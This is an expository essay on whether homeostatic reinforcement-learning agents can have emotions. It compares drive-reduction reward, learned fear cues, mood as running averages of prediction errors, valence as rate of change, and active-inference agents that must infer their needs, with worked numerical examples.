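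The agent's response to a cue for cold looks more like fear than hunger. Rolls gives the sound of a rapidly approaching bus as an example of a cause of fear, and he counts learned signals of harm as punishers in their own right. If the cue for cold is a punisher, its arrival elicits an emotion. The same agent would then have a motivation when its energy is low and something like fear when the cue appears.

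Rolls's definitions separate the two cases less clearly. The agent's state is emotional because the cue has already arrived, but it is also motivational because the agent is acting to limit the cold that is still to come. The same is true of a hungry animal that sees food. For Rolls, the sight can produce pleasure, which motivates the animal to reach for the food. His account therefore distinguishes the energy reading, which sets the value of outcomes, from the response to any learned signal, whether it predicts food or cold.

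A defender of the drive view could also say that the cue creates a need. Keramati and Gutkin describe a version of this idea in the theory of allostasis, in which an expected demand shifts the setpoint in advance. Suppose the cue raises the setpoint by 2 degrees. An animal at its normal temperature is now 2 degrees too cold and has a drive of 4, which it can bring to zero by warming itself. It behaves as before, but now it is relieving a deficit. We couldn't tell from a rat's temperature readings alone which explanation was right. But we know the cue doesn't create a need in the simulated agent, because the agent's setpoint is fixed and it chooses by learned value.

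### Fear or habit

The more serious doubt is whether a learned value is a state that the cue elicits or only a habit. Rolls doesn't accept every learned response as a sign of emotion. He says Pavlov's bell could make a dog salivate through a direct link between the sound and the response, with no emotion in between, and that the same is true of learned changes in the heart and other organs. A rat's body warming up at a cue is a response of this kind, and Keramati and Gutkin class it as Pavlovian. So for Rolls, the original experiment isn't evidence that the rats were afraid. The simulated agent, however, compares the values of warming itself and doing nothing, and chooses between them.

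But an action learned for a reward can also become a habit. Rolls argues that a well-practised habit needs no emotional state between the stimulus and the response, and that animals can avoid unpleasant things by habit with very little sign of emotion. Experimenters can identify a habit by changing the outcome's value in a separate setting and observing what the animal does when it can next act.

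*Animal emotion* describes the classic experiment by Colwill and Rescorla. Rats learned to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. The researchers then paired one of the foods with injections of lithium chloride, which made the rats averse to that food. In a later test, the rats cut back on the action that had earned it much more than on the other action. They must have known which action led to which food, and habit alone doesn't include that knowledge.

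The table-based agent would fail a test like this. Suppose that after training it learns, in a place without the cue, that alcohol no longer cools it. When the cue next appears, the agent will warm itself anyway, because the values −0.76 and −1.44 are stored for the cue and change only when the agent acts while the cue is present. By Rolls's standard, this response is a habit. The rats' overshoot on the ninth day is different, because they had no way of knowing that the alcohol wouldn't come.

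This agent can pass an easier version of the test, which could mislead an experimenter. If it has learned that food brings no reward when its energy store is full, it will stop working for food as soon as the store is filled. But it does so only by using the values it learned for a full store, and it still has no record of what its action produces.

An agent that learns outcomes, like the one Keramati and Gutkin describe alongside their key-pecking simulation, could pass the harder test. It would store that a 4-degree drop follows the cue and calculate the value of each action from that. If it learned elsewhere that the drop was now zero, it would do nothing, because it would calculate that warming itself could only make it too hot. Its representation of the coming harm links the cue to the action, as Rolls requires. The two agents behave identically until the alcohol loses its effect, but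 on his account only the one that learns outcomes is a candidate for fear.

We might object that this requirement is too strict. A stored value of −1.44 isn't a direct link from stimulus to response, because the agent compares it with other values before acting, and a change in its energy or temperature can reverse the choice. But the number doesn't indicate what is coming, so it would be the same for an approaching predator as for an approaching chill. Whether fear requires more than this depends partly on how we define it, and researchers who study animals have chosen a more permissive definition.

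### How animal researchers draw the line

In *Animal affect and decision-making*, Mendl and Paul (2020) define an affective state as one "elicited by rewards and punishers or their predictors". They count a signal as a predictor if the animal will work to get it or avoid it. They base this definition on an earlier one by Rolls but drop the requirement that the action be goal-directed.

Keramati and Gutkin's simulation gave the agent no chance to avoid the cue, but the learning rule implies that even a table-based agent would avoid it if it could. An action that leads to the cue acquires a value of 0.9 × −0.76, or about −0.68, so the agent will prefer an action that leads somewhere neutral. The cue then counts as a punisher, and the state it elicits is negative affect. Mendl and Paul would call such a state in an animal "fear-like", to leave open whether the animal feels anything.

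Mendl, Neville and Paul (2022), in *Bridging the Gap*, don't treat hunger as the opposite of emotion. They use "affective state" for every state with valence, including emotions, moods, and the positive or negative component of a sensation or motivation. The unpleasantness of pain is included, for example, but the purely sensory part is not. Within this category, Mendl and Paul use "emotion" for a short-term state caused by a specific event or object.

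If the agent's drive has negative valence, it is the affective component of a motivation, which makes it a form of affect, as emotion is, but not an emotion. Neither side of the dispute has classified the agent's deficit this way. The response to the cue is closer to an emotion, because a particular event triggers it and it concerns what will follow that event.

Researchers in this field don't generally treat the boundary between motivation and emotion as sharp. *Animal emotion* notes that the English word "emotion" refers to a separate domain from "motivation", but it also uses a hungry rat to show how emotional responses vary in strength. Mendl and colleagues list the seven basic emotional systems that the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp proposed in mammals. These include FEAR and RAGE, but also LUST and SEEKING, which drives animals to search for food and other rewards. Panksepp wrote the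 names in capitals to distinguish the brain systems from human feelings.

Some experiments suggest that hunger and emotion are separate steps in one process. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 study in which Bernard Balleine trained rats that were not hungry to press a lever for a food they had never eaten. He then made some of them hungry and tested them without delivering any food. The hungry rats pressed more than the others only if they had previously eaten the new food while hungry. They had to eat it in that state to learn that hunger made it worth more.

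Neither version of Keramati and Gutkin's agent behaves quite like this. The one that learns outcomes would calculate the food's higher worth as soon as it became hungry. The table-based one would have to press the lever while hungry, whereas the rats needed only to taste the food. Anthony Dickinson and Balleine propose that a conscious emotion provides the missing step. On their account, hunger makes the food more pleasant to eat, and this pleasure teaches the animal what the food is worth as a goal. Hunger therefore motivates the animal through an emotion. The nearest thing to that emotion in the agent is the reward it gets from a meal, not the deficit that came before.

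## The view that emotion lies in change, expectation and mood

Dickinson and Balleine's distinction between hunger and the emotion it leads to could also apply to a homeostatic agent. Its deficits would be needs, and its emotions would lie in what it computes from them, such as how quickly a deficit is shrinking, whether relief arrives as expected and how well things have gone recently. On this view, nothing would be better or worse for the agent without drive, but drive is not itself the emotion.

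### Emotions derived from needs

Roboticists worked along these lines well before Keramati and Gutkin published their formula. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, the 2017 survey by Thomas Moerland, Joost Broekens and Catholijn Jonker, covers 52 papers that combine emotion with reinforcement learning. One of the earliest describes a 1998 robot in which Gadanho and Hallam tied emotions to internal variables. Low energy produced sadness and falling hunger produced happiness. Collisions produced fear, though less readily if the robot was hungry or restless. Restlessness, which grew while the robot made no progress, produced anger.

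The emotion names given to an agent's internal signals depend heavily on the designer. In 2012, two groups let emotions adjust the settings of the learning algorithm. Shi and colleagues used fear to set the learning rate, while von Haugwitz and colleagues used it to set the discount factor. In 2015, Williams and colleagues instead trained two internal signals to adjust a robot's navigation and named them only afterwards. They called one "happy" because it rose with progress and control and made the robot go faster, and the other "fear" because it rose with pain and novelty and slowed the robot down.

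Other designers combined all the needs into a single measure of well-being:

W = K − D

Here D is drive and K is a fixed reference value. Gadanho used well-being itself as the emotion in 2003. Salichs and Malfaz (2012) instead called their agent happy when its well-being rose and unhappy when it fell:

happiness = W now − W before = D before − D now

K cancels out, leaving exactly Keramati and Gutkin's drive-reduction reward. If Salichs and Malfaz are right, every homeostatic agent that learns from drive reduction has a kind of happiness. They defined fear separately, as the worst value the agent has stored for a situation. In a related robot, Maggie, fear replaces the strongest drive in the robot's description of its situation, so the robot learns one set of responses for fear and others for its needs.

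Other models derive emotion from learned values and prediction errors. In 1982, Bozinovski identified emotion with the total reward expected from an action, in a forerunner of Q-learning. Jacobs and colleagues (2014) treated a positive learned value as hope and a negative one as fear, and a positive prediction error as joy and a negative one as distress. Moerland and colleagues (2016) redefined hope and fear as the prediction errors an agent foresees when it simulates its own future. Broekens and colleagues (2007) compared an agent's short-term average reward with its long-term average, a measure close to mood.

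### Level or rate of change

Suppose a starving agent has an energy deficit of 5 and takes a bite that reduces it to 4. If drive is the square of the deficit, it falls from 25 to 16. The agent's well-being, which is K minus drive, rises by 9, so the agent is in a good state if its emotion is the change in its well-being. If its emotion is the level of its well-being, the answer depends on K. When K is 10, the bite raises well-being from −15 to −6, and the agent is still in a bad state. When K is 20, the bite raises well-being from −5 to 4, and the agent is now in a good state.

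The agent's behaviour cannot show which theory is right, because rewarding relief and penalising drive lead to the same optimal policy when future rewards are discounted. Even if agents trained on the two rewards learned at different speeds, an observer could infer only which reward the designer chose, not whether it is an emotion.

This equivalence is awkward for anyone who derives emotion from learned values. At the start of the two-bite meal described earlier, the agent rewarded for relief has a learned value of 3.9 and the agent penalised for drive has one of −1. By Jacobs and colleagues' definitions, the first agent is hopeful about the meal and the second afraid of it, although both behave the same way.

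Prediction errors are more robust. The survey points out that they stay the same if a designer adds a constant to every reward. They also keep their sign when the designer replaces relief with a penalty on the level of drive. Suppose both agents take the first bite and then find that the rest of the food has gone for good. Drive has fallen from 4 to 1 and will stay there. The agent that learns from relief has gained 3, can expect nothing more, and had expected 3.9 in total:

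3 + 0.9 × 0 − 3.9 = −0.9

The other agent receives a penalty of 1 for its remaining drive and will receive it at every later step, which is worth −10 in total. It had expected −1:

−1 + 0.9 × (−10) − (−1) = −9

The two errors differ by a factor of 1 − γ, which is 0.1 here. The factor is the same for every event if both agents have learned the correct values. So agents with different rewards but the same optimal policy will have errors of the same sign for each event, positive for good surprises and negative for bad ones.

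The rate theory and the prediction-error theory also differ on the missing food. Salichs and Malfaz would call the agent happy because its drive has just dropped sharply, while Jacobs and colleagues would call it distressed because it got less than it expected.

Experiments on people favour the prediction error, at least for money. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) describes a study in which participants gambled for small sums and repeatedly rated their happiness. Their ratings depended on whether they were doing better than expected, not on how much they had earned overall. A smartphone version with 18,420 participants gave the same result. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* reports that a model that included prediction errors explained about two thirds of the variation in happiness ratings in three datasets,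 and about half in a clinical sample. Prediction errors influenced the ratings more than the expected values of the gambles did.

However, gambling for money is very different from starving. A prediction-error theory implies that an agent gets no joy from a meal it fully expects and feels no distress at a fully expected pain. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker think emotions may well persist after an agent has finished learning, but in a predictable world its prediction errors would have disappeared by then.

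### Valence as movement away from death

The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier proposed a rate theory in 1990, in which affect reflects how fast a person is moving towards or away from a goal. Someone with most of an essay left to write could feel good because the writing is going quickly. The theory does not explain why one goal rather than another is the point of reference, and in a homeostatic agent the modeller chooses the setpoint.

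Balduzzi (2026), in *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*, uses death as the reference point instead. The Jacobian in the title is a table of numbers that describes how strongly each of a system's actions, down to the firing of a single neuron, responds to small changes in the system's parameters. The overall size of the table measures how responsive the system is, and λ is the logarithm of that size. As the system approaches death its responses vanish and λ falls towards minus infinity. Valence is the rate at which λ changes, counting only changes that come through the system's signals about its own condition:

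v = Σ (effect of each internal signal on λ) × (rate of change of that signal)

In the simplest version of Balduzzi's model, the gain m = E/(E + E₀) scales everything the body does. Here E is the energy reserve as the body senses it, and E₀ is a constant. Valence is the rate of change of log m. If E₀ is 1, a meal that raises E from 1 to 2 raises log m by about 0.29, while one that raises E from 8 to 9 raises it by only about 0.012, so the same food is worth about 23 times as much to the emptier body. A body whose reserve holds steady has a valence near zero, however depleted it is, and one close to death feels relief once it begins to recover.

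Food is worth more to a hungry animal in both Balduzzi's energy model and Keramati and Gutkin's model, but an oversized meal can be a punishment only in Keramati and Gutkin's. It can't be one in Balduzzi's because m rises with every unit of energy, although he accepts that other variables, such as temperature, are dangerous when too high or too low.

Balduzzi also simulated cases in which the signal did not track the reserve. When he froze the signal and cut off the energy supply, the reserve ran down but valence stayed at zero. Valence fell at once when he lowered the signal but left the supply intact. In another simulation, the signal was a forecast of the reserve five steps ahead. A cue that predicted a loss of energy made valence negative before the reserve had changed. If the cue was a false alarm, valence turned positive when it ended. This case resembles that of the rat that learned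 to expect cold.

These simulations show that the definition is consistent, but they are not evidence that valence in animals works this way. Balduzzi says that several of the results follow directly from his definitions. If valence is a rate, a pain should fade when the signals behind it stop changing. He cites evidence that weak continuous pain does fade, but that strong continuous pain intensifies, which he attributes to the pain pathway becoming more sensitive. He says that a strong pain that stayed constant while its signals also stayed constant would refute the theory.

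Most homeostatic agents would have no valence on this account. According to Balduzzi, a battery-powered robot that recharges itself doesn't qualify because it stays fully responsive until the battery cuts out. The same applies to Keramati and Gutkin's agent, which acts just as effectively with a deficit of 5 as with none. A robot would meet the condition if it had learned to recharge and its responsiveness declined smoothly with its charge, though Balduzzi would still ask whether it was a subject of experience.

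The theory is less useful for separating emotions from needs. It counts both hunger and dread as negative valence, hunger because the reserve is falling and dread because the forecast is falling. Balduzzi says that valence alone cannot distinguish fear from disgust, or dread from hunger.

### Mood as a running average

A rate and a prediction error both last one step, so neither meets the criterion of persistence. Mood models address this by adding up recent prediction errors, with older ones counting for less. Eldar and colleagues describe mood as the momentum of reward, an estimate of whether things are generally getting better or worse. *A model of mood as integrated advantage* (Bennett, Davidson and Niv, 2021) builds mood from the advantage of the agent's actions. An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the agent could usually expect in the same situation. On average,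 the prediction error that follows an action equals its advantage, so the two proposals are close. *How mood tunes prediction* restates the momentum idea in terms of how quickly an organism is reducing its errors in predicting what it will sense.

In these theories, mood also changes how good later rewards seem. In an experiment that Eldar and colleagues describe, participants learned about one set of slot machines, won or lost $7 in a single draw, and then learned about a second set with similar odds. They then chose between machines from the two sets. Among participants who described themselves as emotionally unstable, winners of the draw preferred the second set, which they had played in a good mood, and losers preferred the first. The draw had nothing to do with the machines, so its effect on their choices is the kind of carry-over that the shaken honeybees showed and that the basic homeostatic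 agent lacks.

Eldar and colleagues argue that the bias is useful because rewards tend to rise and fall together. When the weather improves, all the fruit trees in an area bear more fruit. An animal that updates its estimate for each tree separately will be slow to notice. Its estimates will rise faster if several good surprises lift its mood and that mood makes the next fruit seem better. A homeostatic agent in a changing environment could benefit in the same way. But if its food sources were unrelated, the bias would mislead it, and it could come to prefer whichever food it happened to discover in a good mood.

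The simplest mood variable moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new prediction error:

new mood = old mood + 0.1 × (prediction error − old mood)

*Analyzing the effects of memory biases and mood disorders on social performance* uses almost the same rule for simulated agents that cooperate with one another. An agent's emotion is the difference between the cooperation it receives and the cooperation it expected, and its mood is a running average of these emotions. The paper adds a step to keep mood between −1 and 1.

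### What outlasts the deficit

Suppose an agent in a neutral mood has an accident that raises its drive by 5. It has learned no expectations, so its prediction errors equal its rewards. The accident produces an error of −5 and lowers its mood to −0.5. Nothing happens for ten steps, and its mood rises to about −0.17. Then the agent repairs the whole deficit at once, which produces an error of +5. Its mood is now 0.9 × (−0.17) + 0.5, or about +0.34.

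The agent's mood is still away from neutral after the deficit has gone, so it meets the strict standard of persistence, which drive did not meet. But the state that persists is more like relief than distress. This doesn't depend on the rate being 0.1, because the repair is equal in size to the harm and always more recent, so it has more effect on mood.

The same thing happens when a disturbance ends by itself. If a cold draught raises the agent's drive and then stops, drive falls back and the agent's mood ends up slightly better than it was before the draught. But the honeybees became pessimistic after the shaking stopped. The shaking may have left them with a deficit that they had not yet repaired, but if it did not, this mood variable predicts the wrong response.

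Learned expectations can reverse the result, so that an agent that expected to recover is still in a low mood after the repair, while one that did not is relieved. Suppose the first agent has been through enough such accidents to know that repair will follow after ten quiet steps. With γ at 0.9, the repair is already worth 0.9¹¹ × 5, or about 1.57, when the accident happens. The error at the accident is therefore about −3.43, and there is no surprise when the repair arrives. Mood falls to −0.34 and recovers slowly, so it is still at −0.11 after the repair.

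A designer could also count good and bad surprises separately. Tiwari (2025), in *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, defines "stress" as a running average of negative prediction errors only, so good surprises cannot cancel it. At a rate of 0.1 and without learned expectations, the accident in the example produces a stress of 0.5, which fades to 0.17 over the ten quiet steps and is still 0.16 after the repair. A less extreme option is to give good outcomes less weight than bad ones. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* tests models of human mood that allow this difference. In the example, mood would stay negative after the repair if good surprises had less than about 31 per cent of the weight of bad ones.

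| Variable, at a rate of 0.1 | After the accident | Ten quiet steps later | After full repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood, with no learned expectations | −0.50 | −0.17 | +0.34 |
| Mood, when the agent expects the repair | −0.34 | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| Stress (bad surprises only, higher is worse) | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Mood lasts longer if it affects how the agent perceives later rewards. If the agent adds half its current mood to every reward, it receives half its mood instead of zero in a quiet step, so its mood shrinks by 5 per cent per step instead of 10. Ten steps after the accident, its mood is −0.30 instead of −0.17. If the agent adds its whole mood, the mood never fades, and if it adds more, the mood grows. Eldar and colleagues suggest that this kind of feedback loop contributes to depression and bipolar disorder. In their account, the loop ends only when the agent's expectations have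 adjusted to its biased perception of rewards, and the overcorrection can then start a mood swing in the opposite direction.

### Whether a mood makes the agent emotional

A mood variable fits the four criteria better than drive does. It comes in degrees and can be positive as well as negative, which gives the agent a counterpart to being pleased. It outlasts the deficit, and if it biases rewards, it also affects what the agent learns about places and foods unrelated to the mood's cause.

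Mood has these effects only if the programmer connects it to other parts of the agent. A mood that the agent only displayed to a human companion could not be a central state. A mood that alters rewards affects behaviour only through learning, so if the programmer freezes the agent's learned values after training, its mood will still rise and fall but won't change what it does. To affect behaviour directly, mood would have to alter the agent's choices as well, perhaps by making it explore less when things have been going badly.

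Mood is also not quite an emotion in Mendl and Paul's sense, because a running average keeps no record of the event or object it was about. The prediction error responds to a particular event but lasts only one step. Eldar and colleagues list the relationship between lasting moods and brief emotions among their unanswered questions. An agent with both variables has a brief response to events and a lasting state that results from them. This resembles a person who is startled and then uneasy, except that the agent's lasting state is not about the events that caused it.

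Adding one variable therefore gives a merely driven agent something like affect, and by Anderson and Adolphs's criteria this state is a stronger candidate for emotion than hunger is. But homeostasis contributes very little to it. A program that plays a board game also has prediction errors, and a programmer could average them in the same way. Someone who thinks, as Balduzzi does, that emotion requires stakes will say that the game-playing program has no emotion because losing does it no harm. The four criteria do not include stakes, so they give no reason to treat the homeostatic agent and the game-playing program differently.

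### Recent agents with emotion signals

Besides stress, Tiwari's agent has signals called curiosity and confidence. Stress raises the learning rate to at most six times its normal level. Curiosity controls how much the agent explores, and confidence limits how far its policy can change in one update. Tiwari calls the system homeostatic because the signals are supposed to stay near their own setpoints. The agent has no energy or temperature to regulate, and its reward comes from the task.

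In one test, the agent balanced a pole on a cart. After 500 episodes, Tiwari more than tripled gravity and doubled the mass of the pole. A standard PPO agent never recovered, while the agent with emotion signals regained its earlier performance in about 45 episodes. The agent with emotion signals failed when Tiwari disconnected stress from the learning rate. In a maze with a single reward, that agent succeeded 89 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for plain PPO and 55 per cent for PPO with a standard novelty bonus.

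The comparison on the pole task put the standard agent at a disadvantage, because its learning rate had decayed almost to zero by the time gravity changed. In the agent with the stress signal, stress never came back down. It settled at about 4, which keeps the learning rate at nearly six times its normal level indefinitely. A standard agent with a learning rate fixed at that level might have recovered just as well, but Tiwari did not test one. Tiwari ran each agent five times. Tiwari also describes a third task, in which the rewards for two keys swap, but gives no results for it. Tiwari only proposes using such signals to stop language models from inventing facts or repeating themselves.

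*Functionalist Emotion Modeling in Biomimetic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2025) gives formulas for a wider range of emotions. Concepts acquire positive or negative value when they are active at the same time as a basic pleasure or pain. Anger begins when the total positive value of the agent's concepts falls too far below its recent average. It protects the remaining positive value, weakens the effect of new pleasures and pains, and gradually fades.

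Wang's only test is a simulation with four concepts: food, home, an intruder and pain. After the intruder has gone and food is available again, the value of food does not recover at first, because enough anger remains to block the pleasure of eating. The simple mood variable failed to produce this kind of lingering distress, which here affects something unrelated to the intruder. But this effect of anger is built into the formulas, and the simulation tracks only the concepts' values, with no agent choosing actions. Wang also applies the framework to grief, teasing, maternal protectiveness and psychopathy, but by argument rather than experiment.

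In the survey *Artificial Emotion*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) report that iCub robots with battery sensors develop "anxiety-like" behaviour as their power runs down. The robots move less, and more cautiously, although no programmer labelled this as anxiety. However, a low battery is a deficit, and an agent with needs but no emotions would save energy in the same way. The description would be more convincing if the robots stayed cautious for a while after recharging.

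## The view that an unfelt state is not an emotion

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux reserves the word "emotion" for conscious experience. By that definition, a robot that stayed cautious after recharging would show persistence but might still have no emotion, because it might feel nothing. Testing what an agent's states do could not establish that it has an emotion. Antonio Damasio and Mark Solms also treat feeling as central, but they think it arises from regulating a vulnerable body. If they are right, a homeostatic machine is a good place to look for feeling.

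### Reserving the word for experience

In *Towards a comparative science of emotion* (2020), Paul, Sher and colleagues report that LeDoux takes the words "emotion" and "fear" to imply a human-like inner experience. He prefers terms such as "survival circuits" for animals. On this usage, a rat that freezes at a tone it associates with a shock has an active survival circuit, and whether the rat is afraid is a separate question. According to Anderson and Adolphs, LeDoux suggested in 2012 that scientists drop the word "emotion" altogether.

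Giving a homeostatic agent a mood or a memory would not change LeDoux's answer. Its states would play more of the causal role of an emotion, but the agent could still feel nothing. He could say only that it had something like a survival circuit, however many of the four criteria it met.

Paul and colleagues call verbal report the gold standard for measuring feelings, even though some people describe their emotions badly, others lie, and memory distorts accounts of the past. A homeostatic agent has no language to report with. Brain research doesn't offer a substitute. Studies typically compare brain activity when people process something consciously, such as a written word, with activity when they process it unconsciously, so researchers must already be able to tell the two cases apart. That can be hard even with healthy adults and simple stimuli, and for an artificial agent nobody has a confirmed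 conscious case to start from.

Unlike LeDoux, Paul and colleagues use "emotion" as an umbrella term for feeling as well as changes in thinking, readiness to act, expression and physiology. This lets them study the components other than feeling in an animal without first deciding whether it is conscious.

### Feeling and the vulnerable body

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, begin by asking whose goals an intelligent machine pursues. They argue that it should have a goal of its own, to preserve itself, as living things do through homeostasis. In creatures with minds, feelings express the state of the body and help to regulate behaviour. A machine with a process resembling homeostasis might therefore acquire a way of evaluating its own behaviour that is akin to feeling. They propose a new class of machines on this principle, drawing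 on work with soft materials. (Kingson Man later built the food-sharing agents with Yoshida.)

Man and Damasio don't think every self-regulating machine has feelings. In *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, Science News quotes their view that today's robots lack feelings. Designers have not made robots represent their own internal state in a way that would let the robots "experience that state in a mental space". Keramati and Gutkin's agent does represent its internal state, since it reads its own energy level, but nothing in their model corresponds to a mental space.

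Damasio also uses the word "emotion" differently from LeDoux. Paul and colleagues note that he has called automatic processes "primary emotions" whether or not they are conscious, and reserved "feelings" for conscious ones. By that usage, a machine could have an emotion without having any feelings.

### An agent that has to infer its needs

*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026), from a group at the University of Cape Town, makes the most detailed case for feeling in a homeostatic machine. It describes an agent that has to meet three competing needs to stay "alive" in a simple virtual world. One part of the software simulates the agent's body and surroundings and stores their true condition. At each step it sends the agent a limited set of observations, and the agent sends back an action. Nothing else passes between them. Solms and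 colleagues call the boundary between the two a Markov blanket, a term for whatever separates a system's inside from its outside so that each affects the other only through the boundary. The body is on the outside, so the agent has to infer how hungry it is.

The agent chooses by active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience. Where a reward learner finds out which actions bring more reward, an active-inference agent has preferences about what it will observe, such as a full energy reading, and a model of how its body and surroundings produce its observations. It uses the model to predict the results of each possible plan. Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, show that the score it gives a plan amounts to

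score = how strongly it prefers what it expects to observe + how much it expects to find out about its hidden condition

This score with its sign reversed is called expected free energy. The first term plays much the same role as expected reward. The second has no counterpart in Keramati and Gutkin's agent, which observes its internal state perfectly and so has nothing to learn about it. An active-inference agent may choose a plan partly because it will learn how thirsty it is by carrying out the plan.

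Solms and colleagues give no performance figures, but members of the same group have published experiments on similar agents. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026), the agent's needs were hunger, thirst and suffocation. Each need had six levels, and each reading of a level was correct 65 per cent of the time. After one reading, an agent with no earlier information would be 65 per cent confident that the reading was correct. A second identical reading would raise this to about 95 per cent, if the level had not changed.

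The agent could also make one reading 90 per cent reliable, which reduced the reliability of the others to about 57 per cent. When it did this for the need it estimated to be most urgent, it survived 41 per cent of trials, compared with 20 per cent for an agent that treated all its readings equally. An agent that sharpened the reading for its least urgent need did worse than either. In these experiments the researchers switched off the second term of the score, so the agent gained nothing from information for its own sake. It still differed from a reward learner that plans ahead, mainly because it had to infer its needs.

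*Two Routes* also tests giving one need priority by making water more attractive to a thirsty agent and food more attractive to a hungry one. Agents with neither this mechanism nor sharper readings survived for 56 per cent of an episode on average. Sharper readings alone raised this to 83 per cent, stronger preferences alone to 67 per cent, and both together to 94 per cent, though the gain from stronger preferences alone may be due to chance. Grimbly and colleagues conclude that behaviour doesn't reveal which mechanism an animal or a homeostatic reinforcement learner uses. Neither paper claims that the agents feel anything.

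### From priority to feeling

Solms and colleagues use the example of animals in a burning building to explain what feeling is for. Automatic breathing normally keeps an animal's blood gases in balance, but it can't do so in smoke. An animal that registers its growing lack of air as bad, and any improvement as good, can change what it is doing before it dies. Solms and colleagues claim that this registering is feeling, and that it evolved because it lets animals cope where reflexes fail.

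On their account, a feeling is a state with valence, a distinctive quality and selective salience. A lack of oxygen has valence because it is bad for the animal itself. It has a distinctive quality because the animal must track it separately from its other needs. It is selectively salient because an animal can't attend to everything at once. Someone at a long lecture may notice a full bladder only at the end, when they can do something about it. The agent is supposed to work similarly. It estimates which need is most pressing, given its other needs and the opportunities around it, and handles the rest by fixed routines.

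Solms and colleagues hold that a system with these properties must have an experience of its own. A drought is bad for a tree, but this doesn't show that the tree feels bad. They acknowledge that valence makes a state subjective only in a limited sense, and they rely on the Markov blanket for the rest, because an agent behind one has access only to its own estimates. Selective salience is also easy to build. In the *Interoceptive Attention* experiments, it is a rule, written by the programmers, that picks the largest estimated need.

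The role of uncertainty is less clear. Solms and colleagues describe the agent's feelings as its uncertainty about its condition and about what to do. But they say in a note that the agent doesn't represent or observe its uncertainty, which is only a property of its beliefs (in their usage, probability distributions). Feeling would then consist of being in an uncertain state rather than detecting one. Man and Damasio's proposal, by contrast, requires the machine to represent its own condition in a special way.

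A further argument is based on swapping feelings. Someone who saw red wherever others saw green need not behave differently from them, but someone who felt pleasure wherever others felt pain would make choices incompatible with long-term survival. Solms and colleagues take this as a sign that feeling, unlike colour experience, can't be separated from its function. But they concede that the argument shows only what an affect must be like if it is conscious, not that it is conscious. Reversing the sign of the reward in Keramati and Gutkin's model would also produce an agent that starves itself, but one couldn't infer from this whether the agent had felt anything before the reversal.

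Solms and colleagues' account excludes Keramati and Gutkin's basic agent, since an agent with perfect access to its own condition would have no place for subjectivity. But a small change might bring the agent close to qualifying. A programmer could add random errors to the energy sensor and have the agent estimate its true energy level from several readings. Solms and colleagues say that feeling may be present even when an agent is merely pushed away from its preferred state and has to infer its condition under uncertainty.

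### Whether needs can be added up

The claim about quality rests on the argument that an organism can't add its needs together. Suppose an animal's overheating and suffocation each rate 8 out of 10. If the two needs were interchangeable, its total need would be 16 out of 20, and it could lower the total by moving away from the heat, do nothing about its lack of air, and suffocate. Solms and colleagues infer that each need is a separate category, that categories differ in quality, and that this may be where the qualities of experience come from.

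Keramati and Gutkin's drive combines all the needs into one number, but the agent's learned values depend on each need separately, because its situation includes the level of every variable. With the exponents used earlier (n = 4 and m = 2), an agent that is 8 units too hot and one that is 8 units short of oxygen both have a drive of 64. The first will still look for shade and the second for air, since each has learned what helps in its own condition. An agent with both problems would not be satisfied by cooling down. Its drive would fall from about 90.5 to 64, and only air could lower it further.

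The argument does identify a real weakness in a combined drive, which doesn't represent the point at which a deficit becomes fatal. Suppose an agent is overheating and short of oxygen, and a deficit of 10 in either need is fatal. One plan ends the overheating but lets the oxygen deficit reach 10, and another leaves both deficits at 6. If drive is the plain sum of the deficits, the fatal plan has the lower drive, 10 against 12, so the agent chooses it. With the usual exponents, the fatal plan has the higher drive, 100 against about 51, so the agent chooses the safer plan. But if the safer plan leaves both deficits at 9, its drive is about 115, and the agent again chooses the fatal plan. The designer has to prevent this by adding a large penalty for death or by ruling out fatal states.

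Active inference also ends in a single number, as Solms and colleagues say in a note. They add that the agent computes this number from a model that keeps the needs distinct and ensures that each one is met. Keramati and Gutkin's agent also computes its number from a model that keeps the needs distinct. In the supplement to *Interoceptive Attention*, Grimbly and colleagues describe an agent that scores a plan by taking, for each need, the logarithm of the probability that its preferences assign to an expected reading, and then adding up the results. A designer can make a fatal reading count heavily by giving it a tiny probability, but the resulting penalty is still added to the scores for the other needs.

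An agent that must keep several things within limits therefore has to track them separately, whichever theory its designer uses. Dulberg and colleagues' modular agent goes further and has a separate learner for each need. But tracking variables separately doesn't imply that they feel different. Solms and colleagues use weight and height as an example of variables that differ in kind, and a spreadsheet can store those in separate columns without experiencing either.

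### Hedonic place preference

Solms and colleagues want other researchers to agree in advance on how to test their agent for feeling, because they fear that critics will raise the standard once it passes. The agent can't describe its states, and they don't think a description would settle the matter, since a language model's talk of feelings could easily come from training to produce expected responses. In a straw poll at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu on non-human consciousness, the experts present chose hedonic place preference as the single test that gave the most compelling evidence.

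When an animal comes to prefer a place where it has been fed, researchers can explain the preference as an inherited tendency to go where there is food, without assuming that the animal feels anything. In the hedonic version of the test, the animal instead gets a drug such as cocaine or morphine, which meets no need. Zebrafish still come to prefer the place where they got the drug. Evolution didn't prepare them to look for cocaine, so many scientists infer that the fish like how it feels.

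Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would behave the same way, but they report no experiment. The agent would receive the signals that used to accompany relief, infer that relief was available, and return to the place even though its needs went unmet. Eventually those needs would grow large enough to override the misleading signals.

The obvious objection is that the drug only produces a false reward signal. Solms and colleagues answer that the same is true of human addiction, and that behaviour can only support an inference about another mind. They accept that a machine without feeling or uncertainty could pass the test if a faulty sensor registered the drug as food, though they add that it would soon run out of fuel. They conclude that passing the test does not by itself show anything concrete about an agent's subjectivity.

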